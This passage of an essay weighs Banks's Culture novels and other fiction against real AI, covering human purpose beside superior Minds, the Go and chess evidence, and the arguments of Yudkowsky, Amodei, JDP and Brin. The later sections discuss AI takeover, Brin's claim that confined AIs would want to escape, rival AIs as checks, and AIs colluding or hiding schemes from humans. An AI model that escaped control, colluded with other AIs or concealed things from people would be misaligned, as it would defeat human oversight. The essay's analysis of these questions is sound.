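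Even in the Culture, her family and friends would still need her in particular, so she would not lose everything. The claim that people need to be needed is therefore too broad. It is much easier to believe the narrower claim that many people want some of their work to be necessary and would miss that if they lost it.

### Who may decide

One commenter observed that people want responsibility for their ultimate goals, but when a tap breaks, they call a plumber without worrying about self-reliance. Letting someone else carry out a decision is different from letting him make it. If the Minds only carried out people's decisions, most people would have little to complain about. But a person who creates the first Minds without asking anyone has decided on everyone's behalf who will share the world with them.

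Yudkowsky says he will not do this on his own authority, and his reasons hold even if many people would enjoy living with Minds. A council that sold a village's common land without consulting the villagers would wrong even those who were pleased with the excellent price. This point also doesn't depend on anyone's need to be needed, the part of the argument that readers disputed most.

One of Yudkowsky's imaginary readers objects to waiting. The future could contain vastly more people than the six billion alive when he wrote, so delaying the better minds to come for the sake of the living may seem absurd. Yudkowsky replies that the past has seen enough sacrifice and that a future that began by stepping on six billion faces would have started badly. This is mostly an appeal to feeling, but he could have added a more practical reason. Creating Minds can't be undone without killing someone, whereas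 waiting leaves people free to create them later. If a nonsentient system really could keep everyone healthy in the meantime, a century's delay would do little harm compared with an irreversible mistake.

Leaving the decision to humanity means accepting what humanity decides. A commenter called Unknown predicted that the results of coherent extrapolated volition would horrify Yudkowsky but please most people. After growing as much as they wanted and thinking it over, most people might choose to live alongside Minds. Yudkowsky's own principles would entitle them to do so, as long as those who disagreed could keep a playing field of their own.

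## Whether achievement keeps its worth when a Mind could do better

In his case against the Minds, Yudkowsky assumes that people need to be needed, and that human effort loses much of its point once a Mind could do the same thing instantly. Banks had worried about this more than a decade earlier and designed the Culture partly to deal with it.

### Work made to measure

Banks writes in his essay on the Culture that people hate to feel exploited, "but they also hate to feel useless". A contented civilisation therefore has to let its members do as they like and still leave them feeling that they contribute something.

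Banks says the Culture can provide work for people who want it by adjusting how much supervision its automatic factories require. Everyone else can take pride in Contact's good works, much as people with no medical training can be proud of their country's doctors.

The Culture's AIs are easier to satisfy. Banks writes that a desire to experience things largely replaces their need to feel useful, and the galaxy has plenty for them to experience.

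If the factory runs safely when the supervisor stays home, nobody depends on her and her control is only apparent. The Culture could make her useful by redesigning the factory to fail without her, but that would remove a safeguard and put the people who rely on the factory at risk. A hospital could likewise let its volunteers save lives by unplugging the heart monitors at night, but patients could reasonably object to the added danger.

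Arranging for people to be useful can be honest if those who pay for it agree. A village may keep a shop run by volunteers even though a delivery company would be cheaper. The volunteers are needed, because the shop closes if they stop coming, and the villagers know what they are paying for. Banks doesn't say whether the Culture's arrangement is like the village shop or the toy wheel. He writes mostly about how people feel, which doesn't settle the question, because the toddler with the toy wheel feels useful too.

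### Ziller's question

Mahrai Ziller, a composer in *Look to Windward*, raises the problem with a Mind. He is a Chelgrian who left home in protest at his people's caste system and now lives on Masaq' Orbital. He says his intense dislike of the Culture helps him write. The Mind that runs the Orbital can compose original music like his. Norman notes that Minds can match even the most complex human art, perhaps with a perfection no human could reach.

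In the passage as readers transcribed it in Goodreads' *Look to Windward Quotes*, Ziller asks the Mind's human-shaped avatar what the point is of him or anybody else writing a symphony. The avatar answers that Ziller gets the feeling of achievement. Ziller sets feelings aside and asks what the point would be for the listeners. The avatar says they would know that one of their own species had written it. Ziller asks it to suppose they didn't know or didn't care. The avatar replies that if nobody told them, someone is concealing information from them, and if they didn't care, they would be unlike any humans it has ever met.

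The reply about concealment is good. Someone who discovers that her Vermeer is a forgery has reason to mind, even though the paint hasn't changed. The reply about caring is weaker, because plenty of people enjoy the music in a café without wondering who wrote it. The remark about species doesn't fit Ziller, a furry descendant of predators whose audience on the Orbital is mostly human. His listeners do share his limited mind and limited life, and perhaps that makes them close enough to him.

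The avatar then compares composing to climbing a mountain. Some people struggle for days to reach the summit, in pain and at the risk of their lives, and find people picnicking at the top who came by aircraft. Ziller says he would be pretty annoyed. The avatar agrees that landing there is rude, and says good manners require the picnickers to share their food and show respect for the climb. But the avatar also says that the climbers could have flown too if they had only wanted the view, and that "it is the struggle that they crave."

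Real artists make the same comparison. In an article on generative AI, Ge Wang, a professor of music and computer science, compares making art to climbing a mountain and writes that "the arduous path is the only path". He also told The Stanford Daily's *Counterpoints* (2026) that the hard things are what make life interesting.

The comparison works because nobody needs anything from the summit. If the climbers were carrying medicine to a village at the top and the aircraft delivered it first, they ought to be delighted. They could still finish the climb for the exercise and the scenery, but they would no longer be bringing the villagers medicine. Whether the avatar has answered Ziller therefore depends on whether composing a symphony is more like climbing for the view or delivering medicine.

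In Ziller's case, it has some of both. According to Norman, the Culture commissioned his symphony *Expiring Light* to commemorate a battle that killed billions. The Mind that runs the Orbital tells Ziller that it killed people eight hundred years earlier. It could presumably have written the memorial, but the audience needed someone else to write it, because a memorial by one of the killers would have been a different thing, however good the music.

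### Result, doing and being depended on

An achievement combines several goods. The *result* is what exists afterwards, such as a cured patient or a piece of music. The *doing* is the activity itself, with its difficulty, skill and absorption. *Being depended on* means that something other people want would not happen, or would go worse, without you. How a Mind affects each of these goods depends on the activity.

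Suppose a disease kills a thousand people a year, and a researcher could find a cure in ten years but a Mind could find one this afternoon. If the Mind keeps quiet to protect her role, ten thousand people will die, so it obviously has to share the cure. She can still work it out for herself without looking at the answer, as students prove theorems that others proved centuries ago, and she may enjoy doing so, but the patients no longer depend on her. She has what she wanted if she mainly wanted them to get well, but she has lost something if she mainly wanted to be the one who saved them. That loss doesn't justify letting people die.

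A symphony is different because a second one doesn't make the first redundant, whereas a second cure for the same disease often does. The composer's symphony still adds something to the world, even if the Mind's is better. The activity of composing is also unaffected. Whether others depend on her is determined by what they want. An audience that just wants a pleasant evening can go to the Mind's concert, but friends who want a piece from her for their wedding can't get it anywhere else.

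A chess game loses almost none of its worth when a Mind could play better. The player's achievement is to beat an opponent who is trying, within the rules, and a Mind cannot do that for her. Her opponent also depends on her in a small way. He could play the Mind, which could imitate a player of his own strength, but he would know that it was letting him have a chance.

Raising a child is the hardest case, because the result matters as much as a cure does and the child also loves a particular person. A Mind might teach better, never lose its temper and recognise a serious fever sooner, but it couldn't replace a mother whose child already knows and wants her. If a Mind had looked after the child from birth, though, the child might have wanted the Mind instead, so the child's love is a weaker reason against letting Minds raise future children than against replacing existing parents. Even an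 existing parent would lose some authority, because a good mother would follow the Mind's advice about a dangerous fever, and on more and more questions she would be carrying out its decisions.

People can still do the activity in all four cases, but that alone may not make it worthwhile. Vyr Cossont, the musician in *The Hydrogen Sonata*, has made it her life's task to play one nearly impossible piece perfectly. Norman explains that the composer regarded the piece as a joke and that almost nobody likes listening to it. Cossont acquires a second pair of arms to play the eleven-stringed instrument it requires, but she is reluctant to practise. After she finally succeeds, she throws the instrument into space, which Norman interprets as a rejection of her society. Her case also suggests that a difficult activity isn't worth much to someone who wants neither the activity nor its result.

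### Unnecessary obstacles

The philosopher Bernard Suits gave the best-known defence of difficulty chosen for its own sake in *The Grasshopper*, first published in 1978. He defines playing a game as "a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles" (Suits, 2005). A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but she accepts the rules that forbid this because without them there would be no golf. The avatar's climbers are playing a game in this sense, since they could fly to the summit and choose not to.

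Suits imagines a utopia where machines read people's minds and instantly grant every wish. Someone who likes carpentry can still build a house, but he could have had the same house by wishing for it. He has chosen an unnecessary obstacle, which makes his carpentry a game. A scientist who refuses to look up a known answer is also playing a game. Suits concludes that only games would be left to do, and that a life of playing them is therefore the ideal of human existence.

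Thomas Hurka, who wrote the introduction to the 2005 edition, has done much to defend the idea. In *From golf to Grand Theft Auto, why do we love playing games?*, Hurka (2019) presents successful game players as the purest example of the achievement people yearn for. A ball in a hole is worth nothing, so anything admirable about the golfer must come from how she got it there.

The philosopher John Tasioulas reverses the explanation. According to *Games and the Good Life*, he holds that achievement in a game has value only because something else about the game, usually play itself, is already good. Tasioulas seems closer to the truth. Memorising a telephone directory backwards is extremely difficult, but few people would admire someone who spent ten years on it, because the activity has nothing else to recommend it. *Games and the Good Life* finds both views too narrow. That is also plausible,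 since people play for company and beauty as well as for fun or triumph.

Antunes observes in *Utopia, "Game-Playing," and Formalism* that Suits's definition of a game has been influential, but that scholars have paid less attention to how it applies to utopias. Those who have considered this raise a dilemma about which games Suits's utopians would play. Games like chess and golf would surely become boring in an endless life, but if the games are nothing like these, nobody today can tell whether a life spent playing them is worth wanting. Boredom is less of a threat in the Culture, where people usually live for four centuries, since many people already play chess for seventy years without tiring of it.

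Suits raises a more troubling objection himself. At the end of the book, the Grasshopper has a vision of his utopia's future, in which the carpenters and scientists decide that a life of mere games is hardly worth living. They persuade themselves that houses built by hand are better than the machines' houses and that solved problems need solving again, and eventually they ban the machines. The Grasshopper fears that most people need to believe they are doing something useful. Banks recognizes the same need, but the Culture has its Contact section to deal with it, and the Grasshopper's utopia has no equivalent.

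### Bostrom's solved world

Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks what people would do in a "solved world", one with advanced technology, good government and no practical problems left. He distinguishes two ways humans could become redundant. In *shallow redundancy*, machines do all the paid jobs and people fill their time with leisure. In *deep redundancy*, much of the leisure loses its point too. For example, someone who runs to stay healthy could take a pill that does more for their heart, and someone who studies Italian to read Dante could have the language put directly into their brain.

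Bostrom thinks life would still have value despite this. People would still have pleasure, rich experiences and activities they enjoy for their own sake. He also thinks they could have purposes, some of them artificial. Someone might adopt the goal of crossing a desert on foot, and technology could strengthen her commitment so that she truly cared about reaching the other side. Other purposes would come from ties to people and traditions. For example, a robot couldn't tend your grandmother's grave for you if honouring her means doing it yourself.

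Yudkowsky had rejected artificial purposes sixteen years earlier. In *Amputation of Destiny*, he complains that the Culture's games, however complicated, are not "things with enduring consequences", and he also dismisses "cute little roles that any Mind could do better in a flash". Gurgeh might have agreed, since games bored him until he played one that could bring down an empire.

The complaint is too sweeping about games, because a chess club can have lasting consequences, such as giving someone her closest friends or her husband. But it is a strong objection to using technology to make people care. If a woman has to alter her own brain before the desert seems worth crossing, the alteration gives her a motive but no reason to cross it. The grave is a better example for Bostrom, since the granddaughter already had a reason to tend it before any machine could do so.

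### Chess and Go after the machines

Chess and Go offer some real evidence, because machines have overtaken the best humans at both. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players, by four games to one in 2016.

People kept playing chess after computers surpassed them. In December 2022, 25 years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, Chess.com, the largest chess website, announced that it had passed 100 million members. Many of them rarely play, and the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* brought in a lot of them, but the existence of better computer players had evidently not put them off.

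There are fewer figures for Go. Lee (2024), in *8 years later*, says that the game became even more popular in Korea after his match, although he was writing on the blog of the company that built AlphaGo. Asia Business Daily's *A New Chapter for Korea Baduk Association* (baduk is the Korean name for Go) reported in December 2025 that the country had 456 professionals. That total is a poor measure of how many people play for fun, because professionals have to qualify. The newest professionals included Yoo Hajun, who qualified at nine and a half and broke a record that had stood for 63 years. He and his parents clearly thought the game was worth years of hard work.

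Professional Go players also play better than they did. In 2023, Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* reported on a study published that year by Minkyu Shin and colleagues, which covered more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The researchers used a Go program to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. After superhuman programs appeared, the quality of human moves improved markedly, and players tried more moves that nobody had played before. Players who copied the program would score well on this measure, but since the programs beat everyone, playing more like them is probably an improvement.

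Openings became less diverse even as knowledge of the game advanced, according to Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) in *The dual edges of AI*. They studied nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021, with about 15 million moves by over 1,700 players. The patterns formed by the first eight moves changed significantly after 2017, when a Go program far surpassed the best human. This is compatible with Shin's finding about new moves, because a new move that a program recommends can become standard within a few months.

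By 2026, professional Go players were training with programs every day. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* says that they copy the programs' moves where they once developed their own styles. It also says that Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, matches the machine's choice over 37 per cent of the time, though more than half of his moves still differ from it. Fans still care who the best human is, and Lantz, in *go lives*, thinks Shin dominates Go even more than Magnus Carlsen dominates chess.

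Lee himself is the best-known example of a player discouraged by AI. He resigned from the Korea Baduk Association in 2019 after 25 years as a professional, and Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol* reports that he could no longer enjoy playing. In an interview in The Star's *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns* (2024), he said that people used to be in awe of creativity and originality, but that much of this had disappeared since AI came. A forum post by towforce (2026), *Article*, quotes him telling Michelle Kim of MIT Technology Review that he learned Go as an art, but "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art".

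The Decoder contrasts Lee with Kasparov and Carlsen, who find chess programs instructive even though no human can beat them. Carlsen did give up his world title, but he said this was because he lacked motivation for the championship match, and he kept playing in other tournaments.

The difference between the result and the doing helps to explain why Lee stopped while beginners kept playing. For a weekend player, the result of a game is a win over a friend, and a stronger machine doesn't change that. Lee's best games also taught everyone more about Go, and he could believe that he had gone further in it than anyone before him. After AlphaGo he could no longer believe this, and it discouraged him much as the Overlords' superior knowledge discouraged Clarke's scientists. If this explanation is right, people at the frontier of a subject would lose the most to a Mind, and those who were never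 near it would lose very little. This remains a guess, since Lee is one man and most of his colleagues stayed.

### Why a job or a vote is not a game

Better machines can be banned from games without harming anyone outside the game, which is not true of most work. Chess players, for example, treat anyone who consults a program during a tournament as a cheat. If a hospital banned a more accurate machine so that its doctors could keep making the diagnoses, some patients would die as a result.

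Players also choose opponents near their own level, so a ten-year-old can enjoy beating her brother at chess even though any grandmaster could beat her. But a company that needs its accounts done will compare the accountant with the machine, and may pick the machine even if she is the best human accountant. Shin Jin-seo can still earn a living because people will pay to watch a human play Go, but very few would pay to watch an accountant work.

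For the same reason, the healthy state of chess shows little about how people would take the loss of their jobs. Nearly all the players in the chess statistics do something else for a living, and many of them are needed in that work. Nobody has yet observed a society in which games had to supply all the purpose in people's lives. The Culture comes closest in fiction, but its people can also find purpose in Contact, the section that deals with other civilizations.

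Being outclassed also seems to matter less to people who never expected to be the best. When Roberts asked Banks how important creativity was in the Culture, he said it was very important, but "only at an amateur level". He said people there make things because they enjoy it, not to prove how brilliant they are, since they know almost any Mind could do better. A society of contented amateurs is a reasonable hope for music, but it is less reassuring for medicine, where patients would want a Mind to treat them.

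Politics falls somewhere between a game and a job. Suppose the residents of a flood plain design a barrier, but a Mind's design would save forty more homes. If they reject the Mind's design to feel responsible for their own future, forty families will lose homes that could have been saved. On the technical question they should defer to the Mind, as the researcher should with her cure.

But they also have to decide whether to build a barrier at all, or to move uphill and let the river flood the meadows again. The residents' having chosen is part of the result of that decision. A Mind could predict their choice perfectly and still not make it for them, just as a friend who knows whom you will marry can't say your vows. This gives human voters something to do that no superior intelligence makes redundant, provided that they really choose. If they ask the Hub what to think before every ballot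 and vote accordingly, they will be in the position that Lee described, copying their moves from an answer key.

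## What the stories can show about real AI

Nobody has lived with a Mind, so claims about how one would affect music, medicine or voting rest partly on invented cases. Both the people who build real AI and their critics cite these stories, especially Banks's. A novel can support only some of the conclusions they draw.

### What an invented case can prove

A story can show that two things people usually think of together can exist separately. Banks's Minds care about humans but leave them far below the Minds' own level. A reader who finds this believable can no longer assume that a guardian who truly cared about humans would make them its equals. The Minds are imaginary, but one coherent exception is enough to refute an assumption about what kindness requires. Clarke's Overlords similarly show that guardians can make humans prosperous without being honest with them.

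Yudkowsky prefers a world with the Culture's wealth and no Minds. A novelist can describe such a world, but it may be as impossible to build as a car that runs without fuel. People's answers to his question still show what they want, but not whether anyone could build it.

Stories can also expose a hidden premise. The Culture's Hubs carry out their residents' votes, yet something seems wrong, because the residents learn most of what they know through the Hub. Many people would say that humans remain in charge of an AI as long as it does what they decide, but this assumes they can find things out without relying on the AI.

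Readers can also use stories to test a value judgement, because they can work out whether they would mind something before it happens. Yudkowsky uses Narnia this way.

These stories do not show how likely a kind superintelligence is. The Culture's Minds are kind because Banks decided they would be. Nine books about them are not evidence about real AI, just as murder mysteries are not evidence about the crime rate in English villages. Films about murderous machines are not evidence either.

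### Arguing from fictional evidence

Yudkowsky calls this mistake "generalization from fictional evidence", a phrase he coined in a 2003 talk, according to *Generalization From Fictional Evidence* by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461. He set out the argument in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), after finding that when advanced AI came up, people responded more than half the time by first mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots.

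Yudkowsky says they treat a film like a historical case, as if the war with the machines had happened on another planet much like Earth, though he doesn't accuse them of believing the film. But the writers chose those events because they were exciting. Yudkowsky borrows an example from Bostrom, who asks when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning. That could be more likely than a heroic victory over robots, but it wouldn't be very entertaining.

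Novelists also can't say "I don't know". They have to choose one version of events, whereas a forecaster has to give probabilities for several. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which the hero creeping aboard an alien ship carries a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, an iron crowbar with 20 per cent and a black discus with 45 per cent.

Adding one detail after another makes a scenario extremely specific. Yudkowsky measures this in *bits*, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the number of possibilities. A hundred bits are enough to pick out one possibility from about 10³⁰. After 98 correct answers only four possibilities remain, so nearly all the work goes into finding a scenario that deserves attention. Someone who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped that work.

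A future like the Culture would depend on several separate conditions. Suppose there were ten, including AIs that are kind, stay around, don't fight one another and have no owners. If each condition had an even chance of being met and none affected the others, all ten would be met about once in a thousand times. The real chances are unknown and the conditions are surely connected, but a reader who thinks of "the Culture" as a single possibility is likely to forget that it depends on all of them.

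Yudkowsky admits that he has treated fiction as evidence himself. Someone had cited Tunç Blumenthal, a character in a Vernor Vinge novel, as a sign that linking brains to computers wouldn't add much intelligence. Yudkowsky objected that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised that Tunç had never existed. Fourteen months later he was arguing with his readers about why the Idirans in Banks's Culture novels hadn't made themselves cleverer to win their war. They couldn't learn how real minds grow that way either, but the argument was more respectable because they were checking whether Banks's world was consistent, and it is hard to learn anything from an inconsistent thought experiment.

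### Superhuman characters and human authors

Banks had to write Minds far more intelligent than he was. He could fake some of this by spending a week on a reply that a Mind makes instantly, or by using his knowledge of the plot to let it guess right. But he couldn't give it an idea that no human could have. The Minds therefore talk like very clever, rather sardonic people, and readers warm to them. A real superintelligence might be kind and still be impossible to follow or befriend.

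Banks also needed humans in the plot. He has Special Circumstances recruit Gurgeh and hire Zakalwe partly because a novel in which Minds settled everything in a few seconds would have no human hero and would probably attract few readers. A society actually run by Minds might leave humans much less to do than the novels suggest. If so, Banks understates the loss that Yudkowsky complains of. For similar reasons, he may overstate how often Minds would plot and go to war.

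Authors can get round the difficulty by making humans the superior beings, because they know what it is like to be human. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* does this to discuss how to give a superintelligent AI instructions. Conitzer imagines that ants could ask people for something, and that people sincerely wanted to help. The ants might ask for more sugar and no anteaters, but they couldn't express a view on a new motorway or a change in the climate. Conitzer argues that a superintelligent AI would be hard to instruct sensibly, which is a separate problem from whether it would want to obey. Brin's human patrons have the same advantage over Banks's Minds, because readers can judge from experience whether a well-meaning human geneticist would cut corners.

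### The Culture in Silicon Valley

The leaders of several large technology companies say they admire the Culture. In *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, the literary scholars Boucher and McAvan (2026) collect their remarks, most of which are several years old:

- Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, called himself a "utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks" in 2018. The company that manages his personal fortune is called Excession.
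- Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, called Banks "a huge personal favourite" when Amazon was trying to adapt the books for television.
- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta chose *The Player of Games* for his online book club in 2015.
- Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has called the series "the best picture of a post-AGI future", meaning a future after AI matches human abilities across the board.

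The evidence that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is a declared admirer of Banks is weaker. Boucher and McAvan's summary lists him as one, but in the article they say only that commentators regularly associate his company's vision with the Culture.

Boucher and McAvan report that journalists and novelists generally agree that these readers have misread what they admire. They quote the novelist Charles Stross, who jokes that a technology company has finally built the Torment Nexus from the classic novel *Don't Create the Torment Nexus*. The joke fits people who treat gloomy science fiction as a plan, but it doesn't fit the Culture very well, because Banks hoped that humans might one day build something like the Minds. An executive who finds the Culture attractive has understood him on that point.

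The executives tend to leave out ownership. *The future of AI*, a post on the blog Language Log, reports that Musk told a technology conference in 2024 that AI would probably bring a Banksian "space socialism". In the novels, nobody owns a Mind because it is a person with a vote, and selling its services would be something like slavery. A company that meant to build the Culture would have to free its most valuable product and give up money.

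Boucher and McAvan are more worried about Special Circumstances. They connect it to the jurist Carl Schmitt's *state of exception*, in which a ruler suspends the normal rules because of a crisis. In their view, the novels give technology leaders a flattering way to think about causing disruption now for the sake of abundance later, and make it seem natural for superintelligent systems to govern without much democratic control. They say the books don't determine what these leaders do. That caution is sensible, because liking spy novels is poor evidence that someone approves of spying. An executive who defended a particular decision by appealing to the Culture would provide better evidence.

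### What Amodei takes from The Player of Games

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, uses Gurgeh's victory over the Emperor of Azad to argue that decent values tend to win. The argument comes at the end of *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), his essay on how AI could improve the world. He says the game is so complex that the way people play it reflects their politics and philosophy, so Gurgeh's success shows that the Culture's values are a winning strategy even in a game that a ruthless society designed.

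Gurgeh's victory over the Emperor shows only that Banks wanted him to win. A novelist with different politics could have written the same game and had the Emperor win. Gurgeh is also an odd example of the Culture's values, since the Culture had to blackmail him into going to play.

Amodei does offer a reason that doesn't depend on the novel. He thinks the Culture's values are the sum of many small moral judgements that are hard to argue with and build on one another. People easily agree that children shouldn't die of preventable diseases, then that this applies to everyone's children, and then that people should work together to save them. He thinks similar steps lead to the rule of law and democracy, and that AI could get humanity there sooner. In his account the values were already winning and AI only speeds things up, so Boucher and McAvan misreport him when they say he thinks the values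 win because the Culture uses AI to short-circuit competition and violence.

His optimism is hard to reconcile with an earlier part of the same essay, where he says the triumph of liberal democracy is "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". He wants a coalition of democracies to control the supply of advanced chips and achieve "robust military superiority". If good values won by themselves, the coalition would have less need for that superiority. He could answer that good values win in the long run and need protection until then. That is reasonable, but a story in which the good side was far stronger from the beginning doesn't support it.

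The passage about the novel also leaves out the Minds. Amodei lists autonomy and responsibility for one's own life among the intuitions behind the Culture's values, but Minds make the most important decisions there. His discussion of work includes a similar role for AI. In the long run, he expects AI to become so capable and cheap that most people may have nothing to sell. He mentions the possibility that AI systems could then give resources to humans based on what the systems think it makes sense to reward, a judgement that ultimately comes from human values. He says that all such ideas have many possible problems. Like pocket money that a child earns by doing what her parents think is good for her, this income could be generous without making people independent.

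Amodei is much less worried about meaning. He thinks it is probably a mistake to believe a task is meaningless because an AI could do it better. He enjoys getting faster at cycling up a mountain even though someone else is much faster, and he expects that people will still spend years on difficult projects and find most of their meaning in one another. This is a good answer for hobbies and friendship, but it doesn't address Yudkowsky's complaint that superior beings would take over the decisions about humanity's future.

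*Machina Deus*, a harsher critique on the blog Continuations, sees "a deep longing for a submission to gods" in Amodei's essay. The evidence is mostly the essay's title, which comes from a poem about machines watching over people, and its ending about the Culture. The critic also asked Claude, Anthropic's AI, whom it associated with the words "loving grace", and Claude named Jesus Christ. This evidence seems thin, and someone who longed to submit would hardly spend so much of the essay telling people they will have to fight for a good outcome.

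In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei recalls a scene from the film *Contact* (1997, unrelated to Banks's Contact) in which a panel asks a scientist what single question she would put to aliens. She would ask how they survived their technological adolescence without destroying themselves, and Amodei writes that he wishes humanity had the answer. This is a safer use of fiction, because he takes only a question from it. But the word "adolescence" still implies that the passage will happen whatever anyone decides, as it does for teenagers. Amodei calls humanity's passage "inevitable", but people choose whether to build each new AI system.

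### The destiny argument after 2008

Yudkowsky's *Amputation of Destiny* asks what could be wrong with superior beings that are kind. He and Nate Soares now focus more on whether such beings would be kind at all. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on the website for their 2025 book, they say they would welcome a future full of strange minds with values unlike ours. But they argue that most possible minds wouldn't share this tolerance, and that a superintelligence without it would probably use its head start to take over, leaving no room for any other civilisation.

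Kindness has to come first, because people must survive a machine before they can feel overshadowed by it. Still, a claim about "most possible minds" covers everything anyone could build, and developers train their systems on human writing, so they aren't choosing from that range at random.

*Varieties of Doom* (November 2025), an essay by a LessWrong writer known as JDP, relies on this difference. JDP argues that AI systems trained on descriptions of the same world learn similar features, so a successor to humanity might be fairly similar to its makers. In reply, one reader quotes an account of AI training in which repeating the process on identical data produces a slightly different personality. Both could be right, because systems that learn similar features could still differ in personality, and a guardian's personality would matter a great deal to those in its care.

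JDP sorts the fears that people combine under the word "doom" into layers, and the outermost are close to Yudkowsky's. One of these is that even generous machines will leave everyone "wallowing in our own inferiority" by meeting every human desire better than other people can. JDP illustrates this with *Friendship Is Optimal*, a novella in which a superintelligence called CelestAI uploads people into a world of cartoon ponies and creates new friends for each of them. JDP suspects that she creates the friends because people would resent watching her be better than them all day.

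JDP then describes the future that many of Yudkowsky's readers seem to hope for, in which humans live on an allowance from a CelestAI and invent ever more elaborate games, largely to forget that "we no longer have an independent destiny outside of its care". JDP attributes this plan partly to Yudkowsky, which is unfair, because Yudkowsky had complained that the Culture's games lacked lasting consequences and wanted people to grow up. But the description still raises a problem for Yudkowsky, because people would also depend on a nonsentient system that kept everyone safe and healthy, and they might need distracting from that too.

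JDP observes that the novella is nominally a horror story, yet its main effect on readers is to make them want the pony heaven. Its author, Iceman, has since retracted it as a forecast because today's language models work "nothing like" CelestAI. JDP thinks Iceman gave up too soon. Even if the forecast fails, the story is still as good a test of what people want, because that use never depended on how real AI works.

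JDP doubts that the allowance would last, since it seems incredible that economically useless humans would keep a large share of the wealth. One reader answers that the share would be tiny by the standards of a civilisation spread across space. The AIs would give up very little by leaving humans the whole Earth, and robbing them would be a mistake if it made AI society even 0.001 per cent less stable. That is some comfort about survival, but humans would keep only one planet while others decided what happened everywhere else, which is roughly what Karellen told them to expect.

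JDP also looks outside fiction for evidence, to what happened to horses after engines replaced them. The United States had about 26.5 million horses around 1920 and 6.7 million in 2023, about a quarter as many. JDP finds this less dire than people usually assume. Horses are better evidence than the Culture's citizens because they are real, but they are a poor guide to what would happen to people who can vote, own property and object.

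The essay disagrees most with Yudkowsky about who should inherit the future. JDP asks readers to choose between two buttons. The first is a thirty-year pause in AI development, with a 15 per cent chance of a nuclear war that kills 95 per cent of people and leaves the survivors permanently without industry. The second is continued development, with a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone and then builds a civilisation worth 70 per cent of what humans would have achieved. If nearly all the future's value depends on industry, the first button loses about 15 per cent of it on average, and the second only 3 per cent. JDP says the second is "objectively" correct.

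The arithmetic is correct, but JDP chose the numbers, much as Banks chose to make the Minds kind. A reader who thinks AI has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that a murderous successor deserves less than 70 per cent, will get the opposite answer. The example also leaves out who may press the button, and a better average for the universe doesn't answer Yudkowsky's point about asking the living first.

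### Brin's case for rival AIs

In *AIlien Minds*, published in March 2026, Brin argues that AI's inventors are relying on clichés from history and bad science fiction. He doesn't expect kill switches to work, and he has little faith in teaching AIs ethics, because their training material is full of people behaving badly. He thinks the tools for a "soft landing" already exist in how modern citizens deal with one another and raise their children.

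Brin's central tool is rivalry between AIs, which he wants to hold one another to account. Societies keep powerful people fairly honest in the same way, by giving competitors such as opposing lawyers and newspapers a reason to expose them. This requires *individuation*, his term for making AIs distinct individuals, so that each can gain or lose by its own conduct. In *AIlien Minds - May-June Updates* (2026), on his blog, he argues that confining AIs gives them an incentive to escape, and that those that eventually do will be "the ancestors of all who follow". He would rather reward AIs for becoming individuals. To support the book's main argument, he quotes a writer who says that defending against an AI-powered attack now takes an equally advanced AI.

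Relying on rival AIs to check one another differs from trusting a single benevolent guardian because it can work even if none of the AIs is kind. A single guardian is safe only if its character is good and stays good, and people have no remedy if they have misjudged it. Rivals need only want one another to fail. Rivalry would also reduce what Pettit calls domination, because no AI could interfere in someone's life at will if another was ready to stop it.

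The Culture's example suggests that having many AIs isn't enough to keep them accountable. It has many Minds, some of which dislike each other, yet they still hid the plot against the Affront from the citizens. Brin's AIs would need a reason to report wrongdoing to humans instead of settling it privately, and the humans would have to understand the report. A jury can choose between two lawyers because it can roughly follow both, but it might have to guess if two superintelligences were arguing over a computer program.

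Duncan Cairncross, a commenter on Brin's blog, raises the more basic objection that an AI, unlike a human, may not run on its own hardware, so it is unclear whether there is an individual to reward or punish. If a company can run a thousand copies of an AI and start more at will, shutting down the copy that lied may do little to deter the others. Another commenter, Alfred Differ, replies that humans aren't entirely separate either, since someone who loves you carries a partial copy of you. But that partial copy can't commit a crime for which you would be punished. Brin would probably need laws that tied each AI to a fixed identity, and those would bring back some of the regulation he hoped to avoid.

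The comparison with children has a different weakness. Parents raise people who will one day be stronger than they are and may have to look after them, which is close to what humans would be doing with AI. But a child takes nearly twenty years to grow up, and if one turns out badly, the millions of other parents and children can usually cope. The people who build the first superintelligence might have much less time and only one attempt.

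Brin also has a chapter on human augmentation, with or without AI. If it worked, augmentation would help with the jury's difficulty, because more capable people could follow the arguments and judge for themselves. This part of his approach is also the closest to what Yudkowsky wants, since it could lead towards parity. On the contents page, Brin is more guarded about how far people would get. It lists the extra material at the end of the book as "We Get to Come Along!", followed by "(in fiction, at least)".

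Rival guardians may also agree on a practice that is wrong, as the patrons in Brin's own novels agree on indenture. Rival AIs might likewise report one another for fraud or sabotage but never mention an arrangement that benefited them all at human expense.
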